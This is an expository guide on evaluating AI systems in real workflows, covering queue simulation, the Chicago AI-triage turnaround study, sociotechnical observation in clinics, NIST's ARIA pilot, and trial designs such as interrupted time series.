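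Computers automatically record the number of changes to a draft and the time a document is finished, but both are poor substitutes for measuring the time people spend on review. A reviewer can spend ten minutes confirming that a sentence is correct and change nothing. In Terribile's data, the amount of editing did not correlate strongly with speed. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, emergency department staff completed notes for admitted patients 3.4 hours earlier with AI. But clinicians who wrote notes both ways had started sooner with AI, and they spent about 19 minutes actively editing each note, compared with 18 without it.

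## Simulating the workflow before deployment

The priority formulas describe a single queue with steady arrivals and a fixed number of staff. If staffing changes during the day, if cases pass through several steps, or if people give up waiting, a manager needs discrete-event simulation, a computer model that follows each case from arrival through the queues and staff who handle it. The program's clock jumps from one event to the next. When a message reaches the repairs desk, it goes to the clerk if she is free and otherwise joins the queue. When she finishes a message, the program picks the next one by the desk's rule and records how long it waited.

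The table shows a very short run. In the last column, a model has flagged the message about a smell of gas, and the clerk takes flagged messages first once she has finished the one she is working on.

| Message | Arrives | Takes | Clerk starts, no model | Clerk starts, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dripping tap | 9:00 | 10 minutes | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| Broken window | 9:02 | 4 minutes | 9:10 | 9:16 |
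| Broken boiler | 9:05 | 8 minutes | 9:14 | 9:20 |
| Smell of gas | 9:07 | 6 minutes | 9:22 | 9:10 |

The clerk reaches the gas leak 12 minutes sooner and two other messages six minutes later. A useful simulation calculates these changes in waiting time for thousands of messages. It should send the same messages through the desk with and without the model, as the program in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* does with scans. Otherwise, one version may look better only because it had a quieter day.

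### Building the simulation

1. Extract arrivals, working times and staffing from the logs. Arrivals should vary by hour and weekday as they do in the records. If the software logs only when staff close a case, the gap between two closures can stand in for the working time, provided the worker did nothing else in between.
2. Run the simulation without AI and compare its waits with the real ones, preferably for weeks that played no part in building it. If simulated tenants wait 20 minutes and real ones wait 50, the simulation is missing something, such as a second duty that takes the clerk away from her desk.
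3. Add the AI system. Each dangerous message gets a flag with a probability equal to the model's sensitivity, and each harmless one with a probability equal to its false-positive rate. The manager also sets how long the model takes to produce a flag and what staff do when they see one.
4. Change one thing at a time, such as the threshold or the number of clerks, to see which settings the result depends on.
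5. Report a range for each result. Runs differ by chance, and longer or more numerous runs reduce that uncertainty. They don't help with uncertain inputs. If nobody knows whether two or three people work on Fridays, the manager has to report the results for both.

### Prediction and outcome in Chicago

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* compares a prediction of this kind with what happened at the University of Chicago. The hospital had introduced a device that flags chest CT scans with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The researchers, some of whom had built the prediction program at the FDA, analysed 11,252 scans from 2018 to 2022. They measured turnaround time as the time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report.

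The radiologists who read these scans also read many other exams, so the researchers took the inputs from 527,234 workflow records. The records showed when a radiologist closed an exam but not when she opened it, so the researchers used the time between closures as the read time. They estimated read times this way only for residents (doctors training as radiologists), who usually read one exam after another, and left out gaps of more than an hour.

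| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean time between arriving exams | 2.17 minutes in work hours, 3.19 off-hours |
| Mean read time | 12.1 minutes with a clot, 6.15 for all other exams |
| Share of all exams that show a clot | 0.32% |
| Sensitivity of the device | 90.6% |
| False-positive rate across the whole queue | 0.2% |
| Radiologists reading | 3 (assumed) |

The device's false-positive rate is about 10% for the chest scans it analyses, but it can't flag the other 98% of the queue.

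The average read time across all exams is 6.17 minutes. Three radiologists who together receive an exam every 2.17 minutes have a utilisation of 6.17 / (3 × 2.17), or 95%. Off-hours utilisation is 64%.

| Scans with a clot | Work hours | Off-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 95% | 64% |
| Mean turnaround before AI | 68.9 minutes | 44.8 minutes |
| Mean turnaround with AI | 46.7 minutes | 42.0 minutes |
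| Observed saving (95% confidence interval) | 22.2 minutes (5.85 to 38.6) | 2.8 minutes (−11.1 to 16.7) |
| Predicted saving (95% range) | 29.6 minutes (23.2 to 38.1) | 2.1 minutes (1.8 to 2.6) |

The program correctly predicted a large saving when the radiologists were busy and almost none when they were not. The match in minutes is weaker evidence, because any prediction between 6 and 38 minutes for work hours would have fallen inside the observed interval.

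The prediction also depends heavily on the number of radiologists, which the records did not include. Staff told the researchers that three to four were usually on site. A fourth radiologist would lower utilisation in work hours to 71% and bring the predicted saving close to zero. With two radiologists off-hours and slightly fewer arrivals, the device would save nearly an hour. The device's accuracy matters much less, because it flags so few exams that a flagged scan skips almost the entire queue. A perfect device would save only about three minutes more. The published range of 23.2 to 38.1 minutes reflects chance differences between 100 runs with three radiologists, so it excludes uncertainty about the number of radiologists, which is the largest source of uncertainty.

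Arrivals also varied from day to day. On about two thirds of days, exams arrived an average of 1.59 to 2.72 minutes apart during work hours. Three radiologists can't keep up when the average is below 2.06 minutes, which would happen on about two working days in five if the daily means follow the bell curve that the researchers fitted. The hospital presumably called in extra readers on those days or left exams for the evening. On a day with 2.72 minutes between exams, the saving would be only about four minutes. The saving on an average day is therefore a poor estimate of the average saving across days, and a simulation that replayed each day's arrivals and staffing would be safer.

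The researchers compare predicted and observed savings, but not turnaround times. For work hours before AI, Erlang's formula for several workers who share a queue gives a mean wait of 35 minutes. Adding 12 minutes to read the scan gives a predicted turnaround of 47 minutes, but the observed figure was 69. The gap is wider off-hours, with 14 minutes predicted and 45 observed. If the missing half hour were time in the queue, the device should have shortened it, but turnaround hardly changed. The delay more likely arises before the scan reaches the reading list, or while the radiologist is busy with other tasks. Omitting a constant delay doesn't affect the predicted minutes saved, but a manager who found such a gap should look for its cause before trusting the rest of the simulation.

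The observed savings are also hard to interpret because they come from a before-and-after comparison, and the "after" period, from about December 2019, includes the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of scans from inpatients rose from 60% to 66%. A few very long delays also account for much of the difference in work hours. The median turnaround fell by 13 minutes, while the time within which 97.5% of reports were ready fell from 425 minutes to 199.

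The researchers had also dropped 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans, almost a third, because the records, which staff had typed in by hand, showed the scan ending after the report. The researchers argue that this made little difference to the saving because they applied the same rule to both periods. But a late entry is most likely to put the end of the scan after the report when the report was quick. If the device made reports quicker, the rule would have removed more fast reports from the second period than from the first, and the true saving would be larger than the observed saving.

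### Several devices and one queue

Hospitals increasingly use more than one device, and *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* extends the FDA researchers' program to cover this. One scenario has three urgent brain conditions. One device checks for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeding, which collects between the brain and the skull. No device checks for the third condition, subarachnoid bleeding, which spreads over the surface of the brain.

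The next table applies the priority formulas to the scenario's inputs. One radiologist works at 80% utilisation, takes 30 minutes per scan, and finishes each scan before starting another.

| Mean wait for patients with | No AI | Artery device only | Both devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blocked artery | 120 minutes | 33 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Subdural bleeding | 120 minutes | 126 minutes | 37 minutes |
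| Subarachnoid bleeding | 120 minutes | 126 minutes | 140 minutes |

The second device greatly helps patients with subdural bleeding and hardly affects those with blocked arteries. But patients with subarachnoid bleeding now wait 20 minutes longer than they would without AI. An evaluator who checked only the two conditions with a device would see savings of more than 80 minutes for both and miss this delay.

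False positives can help patients with subarachnoid bleeding. Both kinds of bleeding show up on the same type of scan, so the device that looks for subdural bleeding sometimes flags a subarachnoid bleed. When the researchers raised that device's false-positive rate far enough, patients with subarachnoid bleeding saved time instead of being delayed, and patients with subdural bleeding saved less time. The hospital can also rank the devices, so that radiologists read scans flagged for a blocked artery before scans flagged for bleeding. This saves more time for patients with blocked arteries but makes the others wait longer.

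The simulated savings and delays were mostly within 10% of the theoretical ones. The program can also handle cases that the formulas can't, such as several radiologists with unequal read times. The agreement with the formulas shows that the program calculates correctly, but not that a real reading room behaves like the simulated one. To test that, the researchers would have needed hospital data with timestamps and diagnoses for every condition on the reading list, which they didn't have.

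All these simulations reduce the model's output to a flag. Baruah and Rathore (2026), in *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact*, instead order the queue by each scan's estimated probability of bleeding inside the skull. They trained their models on a public collection of head CT scans and calibrated the scores, so that about one in five scans with a score of 20% shows bleeding. In the simulated queue, scans with bleeding had a much shorter median wait, and other scans waited only slightly longer. How much the wait fell depended on the AUC, calibration, workload, staffing and the share of scans with bleeding.

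Using the model's scores from real scans preserves the pattern of its mistakes. A simulation that assigns flags at random with a fixed sensitivity treats every bleed as equally easy to detect, but a real model may miss mainly the small ones. If radiologists read the highest score first, only the ranking of the scores matters, as with the AUC. Calibration matters when the hospital sets a threshold or compares scores from two different models. The scans contain no information about a hospital's workload, so each hospital would have to supply its own data on arrivals and staffing.

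### Re-sorting past cases in Wales

Some studies use the word "simulation" for a much simpler exercise. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) evaluated software from Ibex Medical Analytics on 848 stomach biopsies in three health boards of NHS Wales. Pathologists reported every case without AI, and the software analysed it afterwards. The software flagged all 40 cancers, including one that a pathologist had signed off as a benign ulcer. Six of the 40 were in the routine pathway, where cases wait longer than in the urgent one. These are good output-level results, although several authors work for Ibex.

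For the workflow simulation, the researchers compared the software's flags with the original urgent and routine labels. The median turnaround for routine cases was 26 working days at the slowest health board. They assumed that flagged cases would move to the front of the reading queue on day 1. Their calculation does not limit how many cases pathologists can read, and no case waits longer because another has overtaken it.

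The health boards' own records suggest a smaller gain. Cases labelled urgent already had priority, and their median turnaround was still 9 to 15 working days. If an AI flag worked as well as the urgent label, the six patients would have had their results 5 to 12.5 working days sooner, depending on the health board. Turnaround is measured from when the doctor takes the biopsy, so it also includes the time the laboratory takes to prepare and scan the slides, which the software cannot shorten.

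The flags would have moved 66 of the 361 routine cases forward: the six cancers, 45 other significant findings and 15 false alarms. If each moved up by ten working days and the delay fell entirely on the other 295 routine cases, those would wait about two days longer on average. That may well be a good trade, but estimating it would have required a discrete-event simulation with arrival dates and pathologists' hours. Aslam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not reorder a live queue and that the effect on pathologists' workload still needs study.

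### Including the staff who follow up

Researchers at Stanford wrote APLUS (A Python Library for Usefulness Simulations) to include the limited time of the staff who act on a model's output. APLUS ML's *Tutorial (PAD)* uses it to test models that predict peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs that doctors often miss. On each of 500 simulated days, about 35 patients visit a clinic. The tutorial compares two workflows:

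- The doctor sees an alert during the visit and may order a test that compares blood pressure in the ankle and arm.
- Nurses go through the day's predictions and choose patients for the test themselves.

Both workflows send patients to a specialist. In the doctors' workflow, she sees two patients a day, three days a week, and patients who don't get an appointment within 30 days give up and go untreated.

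The tutorial's settings limit the benefit even before the specialist's capacity does. Doctors read 80% of alerts and order the test for 95% of those patients, and 80% of the patients they refer arrange the follow-up. Multiplying these gives 61%, so even with a perfect model and unlimited appointments, about four in ten patients who need the specialist would not see her. The tutorial also cites studies in which doctors overrode up to 96% of alerts. If doctors read only 4%, about 3% of these patients would reach her. The next limit is her capacity of six patients a week, or about one in 40 visitors.

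APLUS then assigns a value to each patient's outcome, with 1 for a healthy person left untreated. Severe disease scores 0.6 without treatment and 0.68 with surgery, while surgery on a healthy person scores 0.7. The final result is the model's gain over treating nobody, as a percentage of the gain it would bring if staff had unlimited time.

Stanford Health Care uses APLUS in its FURM assessments ("fair, useful and reliable AI models"), which it requires for every AI system proposed for use there. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample report on the artery disease models. The most accurate of the three brought the most benefit at every level of nurse staffing. Beyond a certain point, extra nursing time added nothing because the specialist was fully booked. When doctors ignored many alerts, the nurses' workflow compared well even when there were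 few nurses. A manager could use results like these to decide whether to spend money on a better model, more nurses or another specialist.

A FURM assessment also covers costs and ethics. Two of the first six systems went ahead, the artery disease model and a hospital documentation tool. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 for integrating one model into a workflow, so rejecting a poor candidate early could pay for the assessment. But their stated reasons for holding systems back concern costs and patient numbers more than simulated queues. For example, a model for spotting heart attacks in the emergency department would have affected only about 150 patients a year. They also report no results from live use to check the simulations against. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* objects instead that FURM has no specific test of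 model performance for deciding whether a project should go ahead.

### Silent running

The error rates used in a simulation often come from outside the hospital. For the Chicago prediction, the researchers used the sensitivity reported in the device's FDA clearance documents. A hospital can measure its own rates through silent running, in which the model processes live cases but staff do not see its output. Callahan and colleagues use this stage to check that the model handles live data correctly, that inputs and outputs match those in earlier tests, and that neither drifts over time. In the "loud" deployment that follows, staff act on the output.

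Local error rates can change the forecast considerably. If silent running at the repairs desk showed that the model's sensitivity was 70% instead of 90%, with the same false-positive rate, the clerk would reach dangerous messages after 22 minutes on average instead of 11. Measuring sensitivity requires checking the unflagged messages too.

The silent run is a good time to measure errors because staff are not yet reacting to the flags. Once staff act on the flags, a correctly flagged patient may get early treatment and never deteriorate, and her record will look like a false alarm.

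It also shows how many flags arrive per hour and how long the model takes to produce them. In Chicago's off-hours, the formula gives an average wait of about two minutes, so a device that needed five minutes to analyse a scan would usually flag it after a radiologist had opened it. The Welsh researchers could not check for this, because they ran the software only after the pathologists had finished.

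Silent running can't show how often staff would read the flags or how long they would spend on them. The APLUS tutorial treats the share of alerts that doctors read as an assumption and runs the simulation with values from 0 to 100%. A manager has to do the same until people start using the system.

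## Observing how people use the system at work

Once staff can see the model's output, a manager can replace some of the assumptions in her simulation with observations. She can get these from sociotechnical evaluation, the study of a system together with the people, rules and settings that shape its use. Evaluators watch staff at work, analyse the computer logs and interview the people whose jobs have changed.

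### Watching, logging and interviewing

The observer should start before the launch. At the repairs desk, she sits with the clerk, the booking team and the electrician for several shifts, including a Monday morning, and notes what each of them does and when. She then compares her notes with the written procedure. Suppose the procedure tells the clerk to read messages in order of arrival, but the clerk skims the inbox for words such as "gas" and "sparks" and finds 60% of the dangerous messages this way, with no false alarms. By the priority formulas, dangerous messages then already wait about 26 minutes on average, compared with 54 if the clerk followed the procedure. A model that cuts the wait to 11 minutes therefore saves 15 minutes rather than the 43 minutes calculated from the written procedure.

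The observer visits again in the first week after launch and two or three months later, because people often try new software out of curiosity and then drop it. Staff may also behave differently while someone is watching, so she should check whether the logs from observed shifts resemble those from other shifts.

The manager needs a log that traces each flag from the model to the clerk's decision.

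| Event | What to record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Flag shown | When it appeared on the clerk's screen | Whether she noticed it |
| Message opened | When she opened it | Whether the flag was the reason |
| Flag followed | Whether she dealt with it before older messages | Whether she would have done so anyway |
| Flag overridden | Her reason, chosen from a short list | Whether that was the real reason |
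| Danger confirmed | What the electrician found | What would have happened without the flag |

Percentages from such a log depend on which flags are counted. If the model flags 100 messages, and the clerk promptly opens 60 of them and follows the flag on 48 of those, the supplier can report that she accepts 80% of the flags she looks at. But only 48% of all flags could have changed the order of her work.

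It also matters which flags she ignores. The next table applies the priority formulas to the desk at nine messages an hour.

| How the clerk treats flags | Flags followed | Mean wait, dangerous messages |
|---|---|---|
| Follows all of them | 100% | 11 minutes |
| Follows 95% of correct flags and 30% of false ones | 59% | 13 minutes |
| Follows 60% of correct flags and 60% of false ones | 60% | 29 minutes |

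A clerk who ignores four flags in ten may be using good judgement or wasting most of the model's value, and the manager needs the last row of the log to tell which. Staff may click through every flag if they suspect she will judge them by the log, so she should agree with staff in advance on who can see it.

Interviews help to explain the log. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust in AI, 41 relied on what people said about themselves. It is better to ask people what they saw in a particular case from the log, what they did next, and why. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee GPs in Germany described forming their own diagnosis first and then checking it with a language model. One of them said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." A log would show only that the doctor had opened the model and that their diagnoses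 matched.

The model may add work for people who never use it, so the observer should look for them on the workflow map. In Glasgow, they included the staff who had to phone patients about suspicious X-rays. At the repairs desk, they might be the bookers, who now get calls from tenants asking why a neighbour's repair came first.

The manager then adds what she has learned to the list of outcomes and to the simulation. If the bookers get more calls, she tracks their overtime. The model flags about a tenth of messages, so if the clerk phones the electrician about every flag and each call takes three minutes, the calls add an average of 18 seconds per message. At nine messages an hour, that is enough to double the average wait. Nobody would find this delay by testing the model, and the clerk might not think to mention it.

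### The three layers and NIST's ARIA programme

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers. It applies the safety engineering idea that testing each component separately does not show whether a complex system is safe, because harm also depends on how people and components interact.

| Layer | What evaluators study | At the repairs desk |
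|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI system and its outputs | Share of dangerous messages that the model flags |
| Human interaction | What people do with it, and what it does to them | Share of flags that the clerk follows |
| Systemic impact | Effects on the organisation, the economy or society | Hours until the wiring is safe, and other tenants' waits |

The framework covers harms such as misinformation as well as effects on work. Weidinger and colleagues' examples of the third layer include labour markets and smaller systems, such as the provision of care in a clinic. They want evaluators to study usability "in the wild", for example in a real hospital. A team can work on the three layers in any order or all at once.

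Google DeepMind researchers collected existing safety evaluations of generative AI in October 2023 and found that 85.6% were about capability, 9.1% about human interaction and 5.3% about systemic impact (Google DeepMind, 2023). In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) still considered the usual methods insufficient for understanding how these systems perform in real use.

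The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to measure part of what capability tests miss. Its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) studies what NIST calls "the combined system of models and people". *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The applications had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan a meal or plan a trip. NIST tested them with fixed prompts, with people who tried to make them fail and with people who used them normally. Annotators then judged the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires.

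NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the output is not valid or reliable for the task.

| Test | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| People trying to make it fail | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| People using it normally | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

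NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task. Within the columns, the fixed prompts gave a lower risk than normal use for two applications and a much higher one for the third. The direction of these differences is the same if the questionnaires are left out and only the annotators' judgements are counted. The meal planner's fixed prompts were probably harder than most real requests, because they asked for the same holiday burgers while specifying a nut allergy, coeliac disease and "the more raw, the better". With one application per task, these scores demonstrate the method but don't show how often fixed prompts give misleading results.

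ARIA's testers each talked to a chatbot on an assigned topic, without colleagues, a queue or a shift to finish. The pilot therefore belongs to the human interaction layer, and a hospital or housing association would still have to study the workflow itself. NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026. NIST (2026) has also drafted a broader framework, TEVV-Athlon, and invited comments on it until October. UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, describes TEVV-Athlon as a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own risks and goals, including tests of AI agents.

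### One algorithm in three places

Where the output appears can matter as much as what it contains. O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, studied an algorithm that detects bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. A busy academic radiology practice introduced it in three phases between 2017 and 2019:

1. A pop-up on a separate monitor told radiologists about a suspicious scan.
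2. A mark appeared next to the scan in the reading list.
3. The practice used the mark to move the scan up the list.

Neither the pop-up nor the mark alone changed waiting times measurably. After the practice began reordering the list, flagged scans waited an average of 12.0 minutes and unflagged ones 15.5, after adjusting for queue length. Scans that doctors had ordered as routine benefited most, because they would otherwise have stayed near the bottom of the list.

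In the first two phases, a radiologist had to notice the signal, interrupt her usual order and find the scan. A simulation that assumed she would always do this would have predicted the same benefit in all three phases. The practice did not randomise the phases, so other changes over those 18 months could have affected the waits. But the algorithm's accuracy is unlikely to explain the contrast, because the practice used the same product throughout.

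In their review of trials, Ceccarelli and colleagues similarly distinguish decision support built into the clinical workflow from passive alerts. In one US trial with 6,848 patients, built-in support for treating pneumonia was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. The review's comparison of the two types is weaker evidence about the effect of placement, because the trials tested different tools for different diseases.

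### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-screening system is a well-known case of a model that did well in tests but ran into trouble in clinics. It checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In Thailand, nurses took these photographs and sent them to a specialist, and patients could wait weeks for a result that the system could give within minutes.

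Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed staff at 11 Thai clinics before and after the system arrived. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) because their quality was too low. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken for the photographs. Nurses sometimes thought a rejected image was clear enough to judge, but the study's rules required them to refer the patient to a specialist, often at another hospital on another day. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared the patients would have to make an unnecessary journey.

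Slow internet connections also held up the queue, since some images took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. At one clinic, the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

The researchers then changed the rules so that a specialist reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before the patient had to travel. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports the larger accuracy study that these observations accompanied. Among 7,651 patients at nine sites, the system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who reviewed the images detected 85%, at nearly equal specificity. An evaluator could not learn from these figures alone why a nurse might advise a patient against the test.

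### Falling use in an emergency department

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, of Shaked, a decision support system that combines several language models. For four weeks, doctors in one of two parallel emergency units could use the system, and the trial followed 1,138 patients across both units. Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. The time for a specialist consultation was 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, though this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.077).

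One reason may be declining use. In the usage records, doctors' use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who used it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for 60% an hour later and 29% after five hours. The odds of use were about three times as high in radiology consultations.

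Yesil blames fatigue for the decline, which is plausible and fits with reviewers checking less when they are busy. But fatigue may explain only the fall within each shift, not the fall over four weeks, because the doctors start every shift fresh. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or they learned which cases the system helped with. Use may also fall late in a shift for another reason, such as a crowded waiting room in the evening. An observer who sat with the doctors early and late in their shifts could ask them why they had left the system closed.

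Low use reduces any benefit. If the system saved 20 minutes per consultation but doctors opened it for only half their patients, the average saving would be 10 minutes per consultation. It also matters when people use the system. At the repairs desk, a clerk who followed 90% of flags in the morning and 30% in the afternoon would average 60%, but dangerous messages would wait 16 minutes in the morning and 42 in the afternoon.

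The trial's results are much less impressive than the developers' account. Technion UK (2026) reported in July that, according to the developers, Shaked had shortened the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes at Rambam, a hospital in Haifa. The two sets of figures don't strictly contradict each other. If a third of patients need admission, saving an hour on each would lower the average stay by only 20 minutes, which a four-week trial could miss. The two units may also have differed in their patients or staff. Still, the trial had a comparison group, and its results give a hospital little reason to expect shorter stays.

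### AI-drafted replies to patients

Having a tool and using it can have very different effects, as AI-drafted replies to patient messages illustrate. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in *JAMA Network Open* of 983,154 first replies that 1,542 clinicians sent to patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York between March 2023 and May 2025. The centre introduced the drafting tool in December 2024.

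| Comparison | Change |
|---|---|
| Turnaround time after the tool's introduction | 8.6% longer |
| Turnaround time when clinicians used a draft | 29.5% shorter |
| Share of replies sent after hours, overall | 0.61 percentage points (not significant) |
| The same for questions about test results that arrived in the daytime | 3.67 points lower |
| The same for messages that arrived outside working hours | 4.52 points higher |

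The headline of Overton (2026), *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, refers to the second row. The first row matters more to a patient who writes to the centre, because she doesn't know whether the clinician will use a draft.

Suppose the average reply took ten hours before the change, and clinicians then used a draft for one reply in five. If the drafted replies took 29.5% less time, the others must have taken nearly 12 hours for the overall average to rise by 8.6%. Clinicians may have chosen drafts for easy messages that they would have answered quickly anyway. That could explain why drafted replies were faster than the others, but not why the overall average rose.

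Yesil suggests that the tool added steps without replacing old habits. But reading a draft takes seconds or minutes and turnaround takes hours, so the extra steps would have a large effect only where clinicians were already barely keeping up with their messages. In an observational study, more messages or a busy winter could also lengthen turnaround. To choose between these explanations, the centre would need to know which messages clinicians used drafts for and what they did with the rest.

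The after-hours results also show why an average may not be enough. Evening work hardly changed overall, but it seems to have fallen for one kind of message and risen for another. According to Yesil, drafts helped clinicians finish daytime questions about test results before leaving, and made it easier to answer late messages from home. The figures fit this explanation, but they depended on how the researchers defined working hours. Interviews could establish whether clinicians welcomed the chance to clear their inbox in the evening or felt obliged to. Evaluations should record when people work as well as how long.

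A New York University team followed more than 55,000 messages over ten months, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that use of the AI-drafted responses rose from 12% to 20% after the team refined the instructions to the model. Physicians preferred short drafts, while support staff preferred warmer ones. Turnaround time fell by 6.76%, although staff took slightly more actions in the inbox.

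The team could not tell from its records whether clinicians had read the drafts they did not use. This gap matters because TechTarget quotes the team's estimate that reading one added 135% to the time spent on a message. Someone who watched clinicians answer a few dozen messages could at least say whether they usually read the draft or scrolled past it.

Records of edits can help a hospital decide what to fix. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of the changes physicians made to drafts. Messages interpreting clinical findings took the most time each to edit, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A hospital that asked physicians about their worst experiences might hear mainly about interpretation, but it could save more time by giving the model access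 to the appointment calendar.

### Small studies and general lessons

Field studies tend to be small and hard to generalise from. The Thai researchers visited 11 clinics in one country, and the Shaked trial took place in one hospital. Observers also choose what to write down, and staff may give an interviewer the answer they think she wants. Observers can easily miss rare problems on a short visit. If something goes wrong on one shift in ten, an observer has a 41% chance of seeing it in five shifts, and still has a 12% chance of missing it in 20.

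Field studies can help explain why a trial succeeded or failed, though they are poor at estimating the size of an effect, which is the purpose of a trial. If a trial finds that patients stay just as long with an AI system as without it, the advice may be useless, the doctors may not be reading it, or they may be following it while patients wait for a bed. The first problem calls for a better model, the second for a better place on the screen, and the third for more beds. Without usage records and observation, a manager would have to guess which remedy to pay for.

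The explanation for a result can also apply at sites where the numbers do not. A clinic with good lighting would not expect the system to reject 21% of its images, but it should still ask what happens to a patient whose image the system rejects. The 3.5 minutes reported by O'Neill and colleagues apply to one practice and its queue, but any hospital can check whether busy staff have to look at a second monitor to see its flags.

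Almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. Fatigue, novelty and crowding all fit the decline in the use of Shaked, and an interviewer who already believes in fatigue will find doctors who say they were tired. The observer should therefore write down what each explanation predicts and test it. One test is to show the system's advice automatically on some late shifts, chosen at random. If opening the system is too much effort late in a shift, doctors should act on the advice in a larger share of cases when it appears automatically. If they have learned that the advice seldom helps, showing it automatically should make little difference.

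## Running a trial, including the stepped-wedge design

To measure how much a system changes a workflow, a manager has to estimate how the same workflow would have run without it. Trial designs differ mainly in where that estimate comes from.

| Design | Compares the AI system with | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same site earlier | A quick first check | Every other change looks like an effect of AI |
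| Interrupted time series | The site's earlier trend, extended | One site with a long run of records | Another change in the same month |
| Randomised cases | Other cases at the same time | Cases that do not compete for staff | One case can delay another |
| Randomised days | Other days at the same site | Queues that empty overnight | Backlogs carry over |
| Randomised sites | Other sites | Organisations with many sites | A few sites may differ by chance |
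| Stepped wedge | Other sites and the same site earlier | A rollout that has to be staggered anyway | Time trends can distort the result |

### Before-and-after comparisons

A secular trend is a change over time that would have happened without the system. A before-and-after comparison counts that change as part of the system's effect, as may have happened with the pandemic in the Chicago study.

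The American hospital group RWJBarnabas Health uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that software recalculates from each patient's records every 15 minutes. When the score passes 60, the software alerts the phones of the rapid response team, which goes to the bedsides of patients who are getting worse. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports on a study of 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals. After the rollout, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The teams examined 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not surge.

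This doesn't prove that early examination can reverse a patient's decline, though Pennic says it does. The raw percentages correspond to 24% lower odds of death, and adjusting for patients' risk reduced this to 18%. Risk adjustment can't remove the effect of better nursing or staffing over the same years. An 18% reduction in the odds means about three fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, while the teams examined 12 more per 100. If the extra examinations explained the whole fall, more than a quarter of them would have had to save a life. Reaching other patients sooner may explain some of the fall, but deaths could also have been declining over time for other reasons.

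RWJBarnabas Health first piloted the tool at its academic hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review, that pilot began in May 2023, and three more hospitals tested the tool later that year before the rest received it. If the group had chosen the order at random, it could have compared hospitals that had the tool with hospitals still waiting for it. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considers phased rollouts an underused opportunity, because companies often can't give a new technology to everyone at once anyway.

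Researchers can also estimate an alert's effect by comparing patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, which is called a regression discontinuity design. Only the patients above the threshold trigger an alert, but the two groups are otherwise very similar, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applies this design to alerts from the same index in four units of an academic hospital. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, and those with much higher scores may benefit more or less.

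#### Interrupted time series

With a long run of records from one site, the manager can estimate the trend before the launch and extend it. Suppose the wait at the repairs desk has been falling by two minutes a month as staff gain experience. If the model has no effect and the trend continues, the average wait in the year after launch will still be 24 minutes shorter than in the year before. An interrupted time series avoids this mistake by fitting

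wait = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since launch,

where "after" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on, and "months since launch" stays at 0 until the launch. The trend before the launch is b, the immediate jump is c, and d is the change in the trend. In this example, c and d would both be close to zero.

The method can't separate the effects of two changes made in the same month. If Social Security had launched a new AI agent in July 2025, when it began moving employees to the phones, the shorter waits would have looked like an effect of the agent. A similar site that did not get the system can help, because a change seen at both sites would have another cause.

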